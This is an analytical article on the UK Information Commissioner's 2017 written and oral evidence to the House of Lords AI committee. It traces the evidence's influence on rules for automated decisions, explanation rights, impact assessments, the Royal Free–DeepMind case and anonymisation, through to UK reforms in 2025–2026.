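# The UK Information Commissioner's 2017 evidence to the House of Lords AI committee

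## The inquiry, the regulator and the two pieces of evidence

In the autumn of 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's independent data protection regulator, gave evidence about artificial intelligence (AI) to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament. The ICO sent a written submission in September, and its head, the Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham, answered the committee's questions in person on 31 October. The ICO argued that data protection law already covered a good deal of AI, that a new European regulation due in May 2018 would strengthen that law, and that Parliament should not regulate AI as a separate subject. The committee reported in April 2018.

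### The committee

The Lords appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 solely to examine the economic, social and ethical implications of progress in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, chaired the committee, which had thirteen members and a deadline of 31 March 2018. In UK Parliament's *What are the implications of artificial intelligence?* (2017), the notice that launched the inquiry, he promised "practical and sensible" recommendations.

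The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its *Call for evidence* on 19 July 2017, inviting anyone to answer eleven questions. These ranged from the likely state of the technology in twenty years to lessons from other countries. The tenth was whether AI needed regulation and, if so, what kind. The committee asked for no more than six sides of A4 and told respondents they could skip questions.

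*AI in the UK*, which the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published on 16 April 2018, reports that the committee received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses over 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Unlike most respondents, the ICO already had legal powers over some of what the committee was asking about.

### The regulator and the law that autumn

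The Information Commissioner's Office explained in its written evidence, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, that it enforced the Data Protection Act 1998, the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets people ask public bodies for the information they hold, and rules on privacy in electronic communications and access to environmental information. It issued guidance, dealt with complaints and acted against organisations that broke the law, independently of government. Denham had been in charge for fifteen months when she appeared before the committee. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records her saying that she came from Canada, where she had spent a dozen years in a similar role.

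The ICO was independent of government, but it stood to gain from being believed when it told Parliament that the existing law was sufficient, because it enforced that law. In March 2017 it had published a long discussion paper, *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection* (2017), and in the foreword Denham wrote that her office was "uniquely placed to provide the right framework" for regulating all three technologies. The ICO's argument still deserves consideration, but its interest in the outcome is a reason to check who else was making the same argument.

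Data protection law applies to personal data. Under the 1998 Act this meant data about a living person who could be identified from the data alone, or from the data combined with other information that the data controller had or was likely to get. The data controller, usually an organisation, decides why and how to process the data. It carries the main duties, and the individual has rights against it. The ICO's example was a claim for housing benefit. An official works out what information the claim requires, where it should come from and how to analyse it. The computer does only what it is programmed to do, and if the claimant objects to the result, a person deals with the objection.

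The ICO therefore had authority over AI only where personal data was involved. A system that learns to predict when a pump will fail is also AI, but the ICO would not normally regulate it.

The law was also changing while the committee sat. The 1998 Act, based on a 1995 European directive, was still in force, but the EU had passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, to apply from 25 May 2018. In *AI, machine learning and personal data*, a blog post for the ICO, Pedder (2017) listed what the GDPR would add: stronger rights over automated decisions and profiling (using personal data to assess or predict things about someone), codes of conduct, and certification schemes. The ICO would be able to fine organisations up to €20 million or 4% of their annual worldwide turnover.

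A Data Protection Bill was to fill in the parts that the GDPR left to each country. The government had not yet introduced the Bill when the ICO wrote its submission. By the end of October it was before the Lords, and Clement-Jones was one of the peers examining it. He went directly from Denham's hearing to a meeting about the Bill with a group of data protection specialists that included the publisher of Privacy Laws & Business, according to its article *PL&B brings your concerns on the Data Protection Bill*.

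No regulator had yet enforced the GDPR, so much of what the ICO told the committee about it was a forecast. Denham said that preparing for the new law while doing the office's ordinary work felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car".

### The written submission

The ICO's submission (reference AIC0132) is dated 6 September 2017, the committee's deadline for evidence. It is seventeen pages long, well over the six the committee wanted, but it opens with the one-page summary the committee required of longer submissions. It has 70 numbered paragraphs, the last of which introduces an annex of seven compliance steps for organisations that want to use AI.

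In its written evidence, the ICO answered the committee's questions in order but wrote almost nothing on the economic ones. It wrote only that the question of who gains most and least from AI, and which sectors stand to benefit, was "not applicable to the Information Commissioner". When asked about the data monopolies of large corporations, it referred the committee to its other answers, where it barely discussed the subject.

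The ICO pointed out that computers had been processing personal data for decades and that the UK had legislated on the matter since 1984. It argued that AI was a type of automated processing, so the same principles applied to it. But it said AI also brought risks of its own, because a program that learns from the data it has analysed does not just follow steps set by its programmers, and it may make significant decisions about people with little or no human oversight.

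The ICO's remedy had three parts. Organisations using AI should tell people how it was likely to affect them (transparency). They should keep knowledgeable and sufficiently senior staff able to supervise and intervene (control). There should also be effective regulatory oversight, with organisations reviewing their systems regularly and assessing the effect on privacy.

The submission is less consistent about what is new about AI. In the summary, the ICO wrote that in traditional processing a human decides how and for what purpose to process data, whereas with AI a computer makes these decisions. Taken literally, this would undermine the ICO's own case, because whoever decides the purpose and manner of processing is the data controller, and a computer cannot bear a controller's duties. Later in the submission, the ICO wrote more carefully that the purpose and the controller's responsibility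 might stay the same while the system chose some of its data sources and methods. In October, Denham went further, telling the committee that people were still choosing the data and writing the algorithms. Her account is better because it keeps a person or organisation answerable, as the rest of the argument requires, and is closer to how organisations were building these systems in 2017.

Much of the submission came from the March paper, the second edition of one from 2014. The ICO had published a revised version on 4 September, two days before the deadline. The submission refers to the paper three times and repeats, almost word for word, its explanation of how AI programs learn. The ICO had already rejected the view that the new techniques needed a different kind of law, writing that big data "is not a game played by different rules". The technology industry's trade body, techUK (2017),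 welcomed the paper within six weeks and said it would discuss how to support the ICO's work.

The paper had a different readership, though. It was a discussion document for organisations, and its six recommendations were things for them to do:

- anonymise personal data before analysis where the work does not need it
- give people privacy notices at suitable stages of a project
- carry out privacy impact assessments
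- build privacy into the design
- adopt ethical principles, with ethics boards in larger organisations
- develop machine learning algorithms that auditors can examine

In its evidence to the Lords, the ICO used much the same tools to answer a question about public policy. Anonymisation is first on the list in the March paper but is not among the seven steps in the annex, where the closest suggestion is to test systems on synthetic data. Denham returned to anonymisation in October, when she told the committee that she wanted to see more anonymised datasets and was frustrated by people who objected that anonymisation was never perfect.

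### The session of 31 October

Denham shared her session with two academics. Sandra Wachter, a lawyer, researched data ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Mercedes Bunz studied digital technology and society at the University of Westminster. All thirteen members of the committee attended. The transcript numbers the questions 55 to 64. UK Parliament's *Who should own your data?* (2017), which announced the hearing, lists a second panel starting an hour after the first, so each witness had little time to speak. By then the government was working on both the Bill and a review of the AI industry, and the committee asked about both.

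The opening question was also the title of the announcement, and Denham did not much like it. She said data protection lawyers think less about data as property than about the rights of the individual and the responsibilities of whoever holds the data. A doctor arguably owns the record of a consultation, but the patient should still have a say in how others use it. She preferred to talk of "custody and control". Wachter agreed. Bunz was more interested in large public datasets and thought the state should take responsibility for using them in the public interest.

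Denham also gave the committee an answer on monopolies, which it had not received in writing. When Lord Giddens asked how to stop large corporations from monopolising data, she called it "a vexing problem". She said data protection law did not necessarily offer a solution, so long as companies collected and used the information lawfully, and it did not stop one company from buying another to exploit more personal data. She thought the competition authorities had a role. In March Pedder had said that the ICO was working on a report about such mergers, to be published later in the year, but in October Denham said only that the subject "could be an area to examine". When the Bishop of Oxford complained that he heard no real urgency from the witnesses, she pointed to the ICO's investigation, begun in May, into how campaigns and platforms had used personal data to target voters.

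These concessions were useful because they came from the regulator itself and identified a large area of public concern about AI companies that the ICO's favoured law did not cover.

### Public trust

Lord Hollick closed the session by asking each witness for the most important recommendation the committee could make. Bunz wanted procedures that would let researchers and smaller firms work with large datasets. Wachter wanted the committee to back particular amendments to the Data Protection Bill. Denham chose public trust. She said people would not take up new technologies that spooked them, so organisations had to build data protection and data ethics into their systems from the start. Her answer was the hardest of the three to turn into a recommendation, because she named a condition for success without specifying who should do what to meet it.

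The ICO had given two figures on trust in September. The first, that only one in four UK adults trusted businesses with their personal information, came from its own 2016 annual survey, published under Denham's predecessor, Christopher Graham. The Register's *Just a quarter of Brits trust businesses with our personal data* (2016) also reported that more than half of the public trusted high street banks with their data, a finding the ICO left out of its submission. Banks had been using automated credit scoring for years, so the low figure for business in general probably does not reflect a dislike of automation. The ICO acknowledged that the figure was about personal data at large, and only suggested that trust in AI might be lower still.

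The second figure, that 55% of UK consumers found AI "creepy", is weaker evidence than it looks in the submission. According to Research Live's *Half of UK consumers find artificial intelligence ‘creepy’*, it came from a shopping survey by RichRelevance, which sells personalisation technology to retailers. In the same survey, 80% of UK consumers said they would give retailers more personal data in return for a better shopping experience. People who call a technology creepy may still use it, and neither of the ICO's figures shows that people refuse to use AI.

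The ICO also discussed the causes of mistrust, using the example of the government's border security programme, which was automated but did not use AI. Some people believed that the system singled out travellers by race or religion. The ICO called this a misunderstanding and thought that a lack of information about how the system worked had probably contributed to it. If that is right, openness and good regulation should raise trust. The legal news service Out-Law reported that in the ICO's survey of July 2018, two months after the GDPR took effect, 34% of people had high trust in how organisations stored and used their data, up from 21% in 2017. Out-Law's report partly attributed the rise to the new laws. This is only weak support for a claim about AI, because the rise covers a single year and the question was about data in general.

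### Telling influence from agreement

The committee heard from so many people that a resemblance between the ICO's evidence and the 2018 report is only a weak sign of the ICO's influence. However, the report's footnotes cite written submissions by reference number and oral answers by question number, so a reader can often find out whose evidence a passage draws on.

The committee's citations give a rough test of the ICO's influence. If the committee cites the ICO for a point, the influence is traceable. If it took the same view as the ICO, but other witnesses had also put that view forward and no footnote cites the ICO, the evidence shows only agreement. On other points, the committee heard the ICO's view and departed from it.

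The test has gaps. A footnote shows that the committee used a witness's evidence, but not that the witness persuaded it, since the committee may already have agreed. Denham's contribution is harder to separate from Wachter's because they shared a panel and agreed so readily on ownership that Clement-Jones remarked on it. The 2018 report's footnotes also wouldn't show whether Clement-Jones used Denham's evidence in his work on the Data Protection Bill.

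## Automated decisions: notice, explanation and human review

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) claimed that data protection law already covered much of AI. This claim is easiest to test on automated decisions, where the law gave people specific rights. Transparency and control were two of the three remedies for public mistrust in the ICO's written evidence. The ICO treated notice of automated decisions as part of transparency and human review as part of control.

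### The rules in the GDPR

Three articles of the GDPR deal with notice. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data directly from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, and Article 15 when a person asks what the organisation holds on them. Under all three, an organisation that takes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must say so, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and envisaged consequences for the person.

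Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them, such as the loss of a benefit, or affects them about as seriously. The GDPR's recitals (its introductory notes) give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

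An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

The ICO's evidence gives reason to doubt the consent exception. Writing about AI in general, the ICO warned that consent is valid only if it is fully informed, and that many people do not know what AI is or what its use implies. If people withdrew their consent, the organisation would probably have to stop, and might have to offer the same service with and without AI, which the ICO thought could be infeasible. These problems apply just as much to explicit consent to an automated decision.

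### The refused loan

The ICO illustrated the rights with the example of a credit reference agency, a company that assesses how likely people are to repay. The agency recommends, based on an automated decision, that a lender turn down a loan application. The applicant thinks this is unfair and contacts the agency, which must ask a "real person" to reassess the factors behind the decision. The ICO acknowledged that the outcome might be the same, but said the law had given the applicant a "human defence".

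The example does not address who made the decision. The agency only made a recommendation, and the lender refused the loan. If the lender's software rejects everyone below a certain score, the lender has taken a solely automated decision and the applicant is entitled to a human review. If a loan officer weighs the score against other information, then on a literal reading of Article 22 neither the agency nor the lender has taken a solely automated decision, and the article does not entitle the applicant to a review.

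The EU's Court of Justice later came closer to the ICO's version. Its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a loan. SCHUFA had told the applicant roughly how it calculated scores but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and it argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender alone would have to give the applicant an explanation that only the agency could provide. UK courts may consider the judgment, but since Brexit they do not have to follow it.

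The ICO had a reasonable case for sending the applicant to the agency. But a person at the agency can only correct the score, and the lender decides whether to grant the loan, so the review achieves little unless the lender then reconsiders the application. The example would have been better if it had given both the agency and the lender a duty to reconsider.

### Consequences and mathematics

The ICO doubted that a technical explanation would help most people. Only a few experts would understand the "math" behind the algorithms, it wrote, so members of the public would find it very hard to challenge a decision as unfair. It compared AI to computers, which people may use without being able to explain what the main components do. It proposed telling people who was processing their data, for what purpose and with what consequences, and leaving the technical checks to a regulatory system with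 the expertise to do them. Even then, people might need some "expert mediation" to use their rights.

This is sensible advice for a privacy notice, but it is less helpful to someone who has already been refused. They may know that a low score can lead to a refusal, but not why their own score is low, and without some reasons they have little to contest.

Denham dealt with this better on 23 January 2018, when she appeared before MPs holding their own inquiry into algorithms. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) records her calling for "a layered approach to transparency". The person affected should get an explanation of the decision, while the regulator might need to see the training data, the factors programmed into the system and the question it had learned to answer. She did not think publishing code would help the public understand anything.

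The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that under Article 15 the person could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A general warning about consequences would not be enough, and neither would a complex formula, which supports the ICO's view of the mathematics. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

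The ICO acknowledged other weaknesses in these rights. People cannot use them if they do not know that a decision is automated. Human review is also hard to provide at scale. The ICO gave the example of large e-commerce sites that use AI to settle disputes between buyers and sellers. These sites would struggle to offer human review in so many cases.

The ICO also reported that it received very few complaints about AI or automated decisions. It took this as a sign that organisations were on the whole using the technology responsibly, but added in brackets that the public might be unaware of it. Low complaint numbers are consistent with both explanations. The ICO should have given the second at least equal weight, since it had just explained that people often would not know about automated decisions.

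### Black boxes

The committee had asked when it was acceptable to use a "black box", a system whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow. The ICO replied that the law already let organisations withhold trade secrets about the logic of a decision, or details that would prejudice law enforcement, whether or not they used AI. But it saw a separate problem if nobody understood how a system got from input to output, and asked how an organisation with "zero transparency" could demonstrate that it was complying with the law.

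At the committee's October hearing, Lord Holmes asked whether black-box algorithms should be restricted in high-risk fields such as health, finance and the military. Wachter suggested audits or certification for systems that could not be explained. Denham agreed that no black box should be completely free of oversight and accountability, but she did not call for any to be banned. She said the committee should look at each sector and its exemptions separately.

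The Commissioner was firmer with MPs in January. She told them that opaque algorithms "are not going to comply with data protection" when sensitive personal data was involved and the decisions affected people's lives. Many companies had told her that explaining neural networks would be too hard, but she preferred to follow other experts, who had said it was an engineering problem that could be solved. She also wanted a human to have the final say on sentencing and parole.

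### Whether there was a right to explanation

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote in its 2018 report that witnesses had frequently observed that Article 22 contains a "right to an explanation". The committee then described the article as though the witnesses were correct, saying that someone subject to a fully automated decision could ask how it was reached or ask for a human to make it.

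Recital 71 lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have, but Article 22 does not mention one, and recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles without creating duties themselves. The committee also wrote, incorrectly, that Article 22 does not apply to decisions based on explicit consent. Consent lifts the article's restriction, but people keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

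Wachter had published the best-known argument against such a right earlier in 2017, in an article with Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted an explanation in the binding text but the final version left it in the recital, which suggested a deliberate choice. Articles 13 and 14 could not require reasons for a particular decision, because organisations have to provide the information these articles cover before they make one. Article 15 uses the same wording, including "envisaged" consequences, so they concluded that it too promised only a general account of how the system worked.

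Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people to use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. People can also make a request under Article 15 after the decision. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment largely vindicated Selbst and Powles on Article 15. Wachter and her co-authors were still correct about Article 22, so the committee had attributed the right to an explanation to the wrong article, when nobody could yet be sure that the right existed.

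The error does not come from the ICO's evidence, which was not among the seven submissions the committee cited for the claim about Article 22. Wachter had also hinted to the committee in October that the right to explanation was not yet binding, when she welcomed a proposed amendment to make it "legally binding". Denham told MPs the opposite in January, saying that a right to explanation would be part of UK law once the GDPR applied, though she did not say which article contained it.

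### What the committee recommended

The ICO's influence can be seen in the committee's view of what the public needs to know. The committee quoted the ICO's advice to be realistic about people's technical understanding and to concentrate on consequences. It then concluded that people should know how and when AI is used to make decisions about them, and what the implications are for them personally.

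The committee wanted the planned AI Council, an industry body, to consider voluntary ways of telling consumers when companies used AI for "significant or sensitive decisions". It told industry to learn from AdChoices, a labelling scheme for targeted advertising that the committee called "largely ineffective". Doteveryone, a think tank, had suggested requiring organisations to declare their use of AI, much as they do with CCTV.

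A voluntary scheme could have covered cases outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, such as those in which AI only advises a person. But for solely automated decisions with serious effects, notice became a stronger legal duty less than six weeks after the committee published its report. The committee's conclusions on notice do not mention this change. They also do little to address the ICO's concern that people cannot challenge what they do not know about, because a company that does not want to tell people it uses AI can stay out of a voluntary scheme.

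The committee was much stricter about explanation. It used "intelligibility" to cover both technical transparency, which lets experts see how a system is put together, and explainability, which means the system can give the information and logic behind a decision. It accepted that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems. But it wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in safety-critical fields, even if this made it somewhat less accurate.

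The committee also declared it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could produce a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions, which might delay some uses of deep neural networks. The ICO had not asked for this blanket condition. The committee cited the ICO's submission, with three others, for the view that the GDPR gave added impetus to work on explainable AI, but the submission supports that view only loosely, through its question about how an opaque system could be shown to comply.

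Some witnesses had given reasons to be wary of such a condition, noting that human decisions can also be impenetrable and that limiting AI to techniques people fully understand would limit what it can do. Experts from the University of Edinburgh proposed licensing critical systems that passed standard tests, regardless of how they worked. The committee reported these arguments but did not really answer them. If a diagnostic system is more accurate than doctors but cannot give its reasons, keeping it out of use may harm patients. The lack of reasons does more damage in a loan or parole decision, because the person needs them to challenge the outcome. The committee had just written that explanations should vary with the context, which makes its single condition for all high-impact systems hard to justify.

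### Decisions that are only partly automated

Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, thought the legal safeguards missed most of the important decisions. He told the committee that few highly significant decisions were fully automated. Organisations more often used AI to support a human decision, for example in detecting child abuse. The decisions they did fully automate were seldom significant individually, though they might add up over time. He preferred the approach of France's Digital Republic Act 2016, which covers decisions that public bodies take on the basis of an algorithm, even if a person is involved.

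This is a serious objection to the ICO's case because, in the loan example, the applicant may lose the "human defence" once a loan officer takes a real part in the refusal. The committee shared Veale's concern, but its recommendations on intelligibility do not include a change to the Data Protection Bill.

Section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 kept the word "solely". It added safeguards for automated decisions that a law requires or authorises, addressing the gap in Article 22 that Wachter had pointed out to the committee. The organisation had to notify the person of such a decision in writing. The person then had a month to ask it either to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not solely automated. Parliament did not require the organisation to explain the decision. A loan applicant would normally have had to rely on Article 22 instead, because lenders automate refusals by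 choice and not because a law tells them to.

### The guidance of 2020

The 2018 report asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's planned advisory body, to produce guidance on intelligibility. It named the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, among the bodies to consult, but not the ICO. The guidance organisations received originated instead in the Hall-Pesenti review, a government-commissioned report on the AI industry. In October 2017, the review recommended that the ICO and the Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. Denham called this "a very positive recommendation" at the Lords hearing, and in January 2018 she told MPs that the work was under way.

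The two bodies published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* in May 2020. It describes six kinds of explanation:

- the reasons for a decision
- who is responsible for it
- what data went into it
- what the organisation did to make it fair
- how safe and reliable the system is
- what effect it may have on people

The "consequences" the ICO referred to in 2017 were now one of six items in the guidance. The guidance also took more account of context than the committee's condition did. In citizens' juries held for the project in 2019, participants tended to put accuracy ahead of explanation in medical cases, but cared more about explanation in recruitment and criminal justice. The guidance was not a statutory code, so an organisation could depart from it without breaking the law.

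### The 2025 Act and the code to come

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts this and a related reform among the most material departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. The EU has kept the old restriction, which Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) links to an €825 million fine for Uber.

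A UK lender no longer has to fit an automated refusal into one of the three exceptions. It can rely on its own legitimate interests, for instance, provided it puts the safeguards in place. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the tighter rules still apply to sensitive data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

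People can challenge an automated decision only if they know about it, which the ICO had identified as a weakness in 2017. The 2025 Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations to give people information about automated decisions that affect them. Organisations must also let people comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. How much this helps will depend on how detailed the information is.

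The Act also addresses Veale's problem in more detail, though it does not adopt the French solution. A decision is now solely automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement, so having a person merely approve whatever the computer recommends should not take it outside the rules. Organisations may still get this wrong. According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, the ICO found significant compliance gaps in automated recruitment, particularly at organisations that claimed to include human review.

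The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published in draft on 31 March, covers how to tell whether a decision is solely automated and what the safeguards require. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The guidance is meant to inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Pinsent Masons reported that the ICO promised in its 2025 AI strategy to publish the code within a year, but the regulations requiring it came into force only on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. Courts will have to take the final code into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), so it should carry more weight than the 2020 guidance.

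The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. To inform the code, the ICO was also collecting evidence until 20 November on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, lists who counts as the data controller among the themes of this call for evidence. The loan example left much the same question open in 2017, when the only candidates were an agency and a lender.

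## Assessment, audit and the sharing of health data

The ICO doubted that most people could use their rights over automated decisions without help, so in its written evidence it placed much of the responsibility on the organisations using AI. The ICO said they should assess the risks before they start, check the results afterwards, and be able to show the regulator that they have done both.

### Why not rely on consent?

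The Information Commissioner's Office wrote that people misunderstand consent, seeing it both as a cure-all and as something the law always requires. It described the problems of informing people about AI and of running a second, AI-free service for those who withdraw consent. It also pointed to "consent fatigue". People already faced repeated requests to accept cookies, and many might prefer services that simply used their data responsibly.

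The ICO added that an organisation could normally use AI without consent if the activity was legitimate and had no detrimental effect on people, though sensitive data needed more care. This is too simple, because a lender may lawfully refuse a risky applicant even though the refusal is detrimental to that person. The 1998 Act required an organisation's legitimate interests to be weighed against any unwarranted prejudice to the individual.

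Wachter took a different view in October, telling the committee that data protection was "very much based on consent" and that people should always be able to withdraw it. The government also seems to have missed the ICO's point. The business department's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) refers to small firms getting access to personal data only "where consent is explicitly given".

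The ICO was right that ticking a box gives people very little protection. But without a consent requirement, people lose their veto over the use of their data, and the organisation that wants to use it decides whether that use is allowed. The ICO's approach therefore depends on how good the assessments are and whether anyone checks them.

### The seven steps

The annex to the ICO's submission sets out seven steps for an organisation that wants to use AI, with the detection of benefit fraud as its example:

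1. Decide what the processing is meant to achieve, such as detecting fraudulent claims, and why AI is a necessary and proportionate way to do it.
2. Specify which data the system may use, and set limits on "algorithmic self-improvement".
3. Test the system on synthetic data or, failing that, a small sample of live data, and check whether it detects fraud accurately.
4. Before launch, work out how to tell the public about the use of their data and of AI.
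5. Audit the system regularly to check that it uses the correct data and analyses it as designed.
6. Review the outcomes periodically, and modify or replace a system that no longer meets its objectives.
7. Set up procedures for queries and complaints, including a way to retake a decision with some human involvement.

Most of this would be good advice for any large computer system, but the limits on self-improvement are specific to AI. The ICO gave the example of an algorithm that picks out airport passengers for counter-terrorism checks. With experience it might become more accurate and stop fewer innocent people, but it might also drift from what its operators intended. The ICO did not explain how to set a limit. In the benefits example, a limit might let the software suggest new warning signs of fraud but not act on them until an official had approved them.

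A more serious gap is that none of the seven steps specifically checks whether a fraud detector wrongly flags one group of claimants far more often than another. It could do so even if it used the right data, worked as designed and caught plenty of fraud. Elsewhere in the submission, the ICO mentioned research on gender and ethnic bias and recommended broader ethical impact assessments, but it left both out of the annex.

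The problem later arose in a case almost identical to the ICO's example. The Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to flag possible fraud in claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In February 2024 its own analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the system selected. The department said a person always made the final decision, but the system still influenced whom officials investigated.

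### Accountability and outside checks

The ICO used the term "algorithmic accountability" for an organisation's duty to give the regulator evidence of how it had assessed and audited the effects of its AI. It expected that this might need automated tools and new audit methods. Although the ICO told Parliament that existing law could cope, it admitted that the Commissioner would have to recruit more technical experts to audit and investigate AI.

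The ICO hoped that private auditors would carry out some of the compliance checks. Under the GDPR, expert third parties could certify that an organisation complied with the law, and Denham told the committee that her office could certify an industry's approach to fairness in automated decisions. Certification has developed slowly. The ICO approved its first three sets of criteria in August 2021. They covered the disposal of IT equipment, age checks and children's online services, and none provided a general certificate for AI.

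The GDPR also made data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) compulsory for high-risk processing. Denham stressed that her office could review them. Wachter thought organisations might have to ask the regulator's permission, and wanted the assessments made public. The law requires an organisation to consult the ICO only if its DPIA shows a high risk that it cannot reduce, and does not require it to publish the DPIA. Many DPIAs therefore stay internal unless the ICO asks for them.

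The 2018 report of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence includes a box about data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), based on the ICO's guidance. The box correctly lists what a DPIA must contain: a description of the processing, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, the risks to individuals, and the measures to address them. But it reads as though a DPIA is needed only when an organisation uses new technology, whereas the GDPR requires one for any high-risk processing. It also leaves out the duty to consult the ICO about risks that remain after those measures.

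### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The ICO's main example of enforcement involved the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust. In 2015 the trust began working with DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, on Streams, an app meant to alert doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. The trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test the app.

In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. The trust had not told patients enough about what it was doing, and the ICO was not persuaded that a test needed so many records. The ICO held the trust responsible as data controller but did not fine it. Instead, the trust signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an independent audit.

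Lord Hollick asked Denham in October whether the trust had consulted her office beforehand. "No, they did not," she replied, adding that the ICO was disappointed but that the 1998 Act had not required consultation. According to the House of Lords committee's transcript, she said the ICO would have examined the contract, questioned the decision not to anonymise the records, and asked for an impact assessment, which did not exist. She pointed out that the new law would require a DPIA for such an arrangement. A trust that believed it had dealt with the risks could still go ahead without consulting her.

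Her point about anonymisation applies only partly to this case, because an app that warns a doctor about a particular patient needs data that identifies the patient. But the trust could have used synthetic or anonymised records for early tests, much as the ICO recommends in its third step.

The ICO also introduced DeepMind as an AI company without mentioning that Streams did not use AI. The committee notes this in its box on DeepMind and explains that the case still raised questions about using patient data that are relevant to AI. The box describes the ICO's ruling accurately but omits the undertaking. DeepMind's work with Moorfields Eye Hospital, which used anonymised scans to train software to recognise eye disease, would have been a better example of AI in healthcare.

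The committee wrote that there must be "no repeat" of the Royal Free controversy. It worried that hospitals were making separate deals with companies that had more experienced negotiators, and that the hospitals might undervalue their data. DeepMind had given the Royal Free five years' free use of its Streams app in exchange for testing it. The committee asked NHS Digital and the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information, to publish a framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018, with support from the ICO.

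The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit that the undertaking required, and in June 2018 it concluded the trust's use of Streams was lawful. In July 2019 the ICO said it had no outstanding concerns about the current use of the app and that the trust had completed everything it had promised. Google took over DeepMind's health team that year and announced in 2021 that it would retire Streams.

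Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of the 1.6 million patients. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. The claim had to rest on facts that applied to everyone in the group, and those facts alone did not show that each person had a realistic case. The ICO's intervention had changed what the trust did, so the failure of the group claim supports the ICO's view that individuals cannot be expected to police the use of their data.

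### Control of data

The committee began its inquiry by asking who should own data. In paragraph 62 of its report, it explained that it had come to prefer control to ownership because "custody and control" were better established in law. Denham had used that phrase in October. The footnote cites her, Wachter, Bunz and all three witnesses from the following session, so the change can be traced partly to the ICO.

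The agreement was less complete than the footnote implies. Bunz first argued that the state should own large public datasets, and only later said that she was talking about responsibility, not ownership. The committee also credited Bunz and Denham with observing that data can gain value each time someone processes it. In the transcript, Viscount Ridley, a member of the committee, said this in a question to the witnesses.

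### Is anonymisation good enough?

In paragraph 72 the committee sided with Denham on anonymisation. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute (ODI), which promotes wider access to data, had warned that AI was very efficient at re-identifying people. It can match a dataset stripped of names against other information to work out who is in it. Removing more detail makes this harder but may leave the data less useful. According to the committee, Denham replied that this view was unrealistic and said "there is anonymisation that is sufficient".

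Denham spoke in the session before Thereaux's, so she was not answering him. Bunz had just said that data could never be fully anonymised. Thereaux argued more specifically that anonymisation was temporary, because a dataset that is safe today may not be safe once better tools or more data become available. Denham did mention that the Data Protection Bill would make deliberate re-identification a crime. That might deter some people, but a published dataset cannot be recalled, and prosecuting someone does not restore the privacy of the people in it.

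The committee accepted that the methods had flaws and would need updating, but was satisfied that they were good enough for most purposes. That conclusion is reasonable if "sufficient" depends on who can get the data and what else they know. Wachter had described one way to limit access, in which researchers query a database without receiving the records. The ICO's March 2025 guidance takes a similar approach to risk. Organisations must make identification sufficiently unlikely, rather than impossible, and review that judgement as technology changes.

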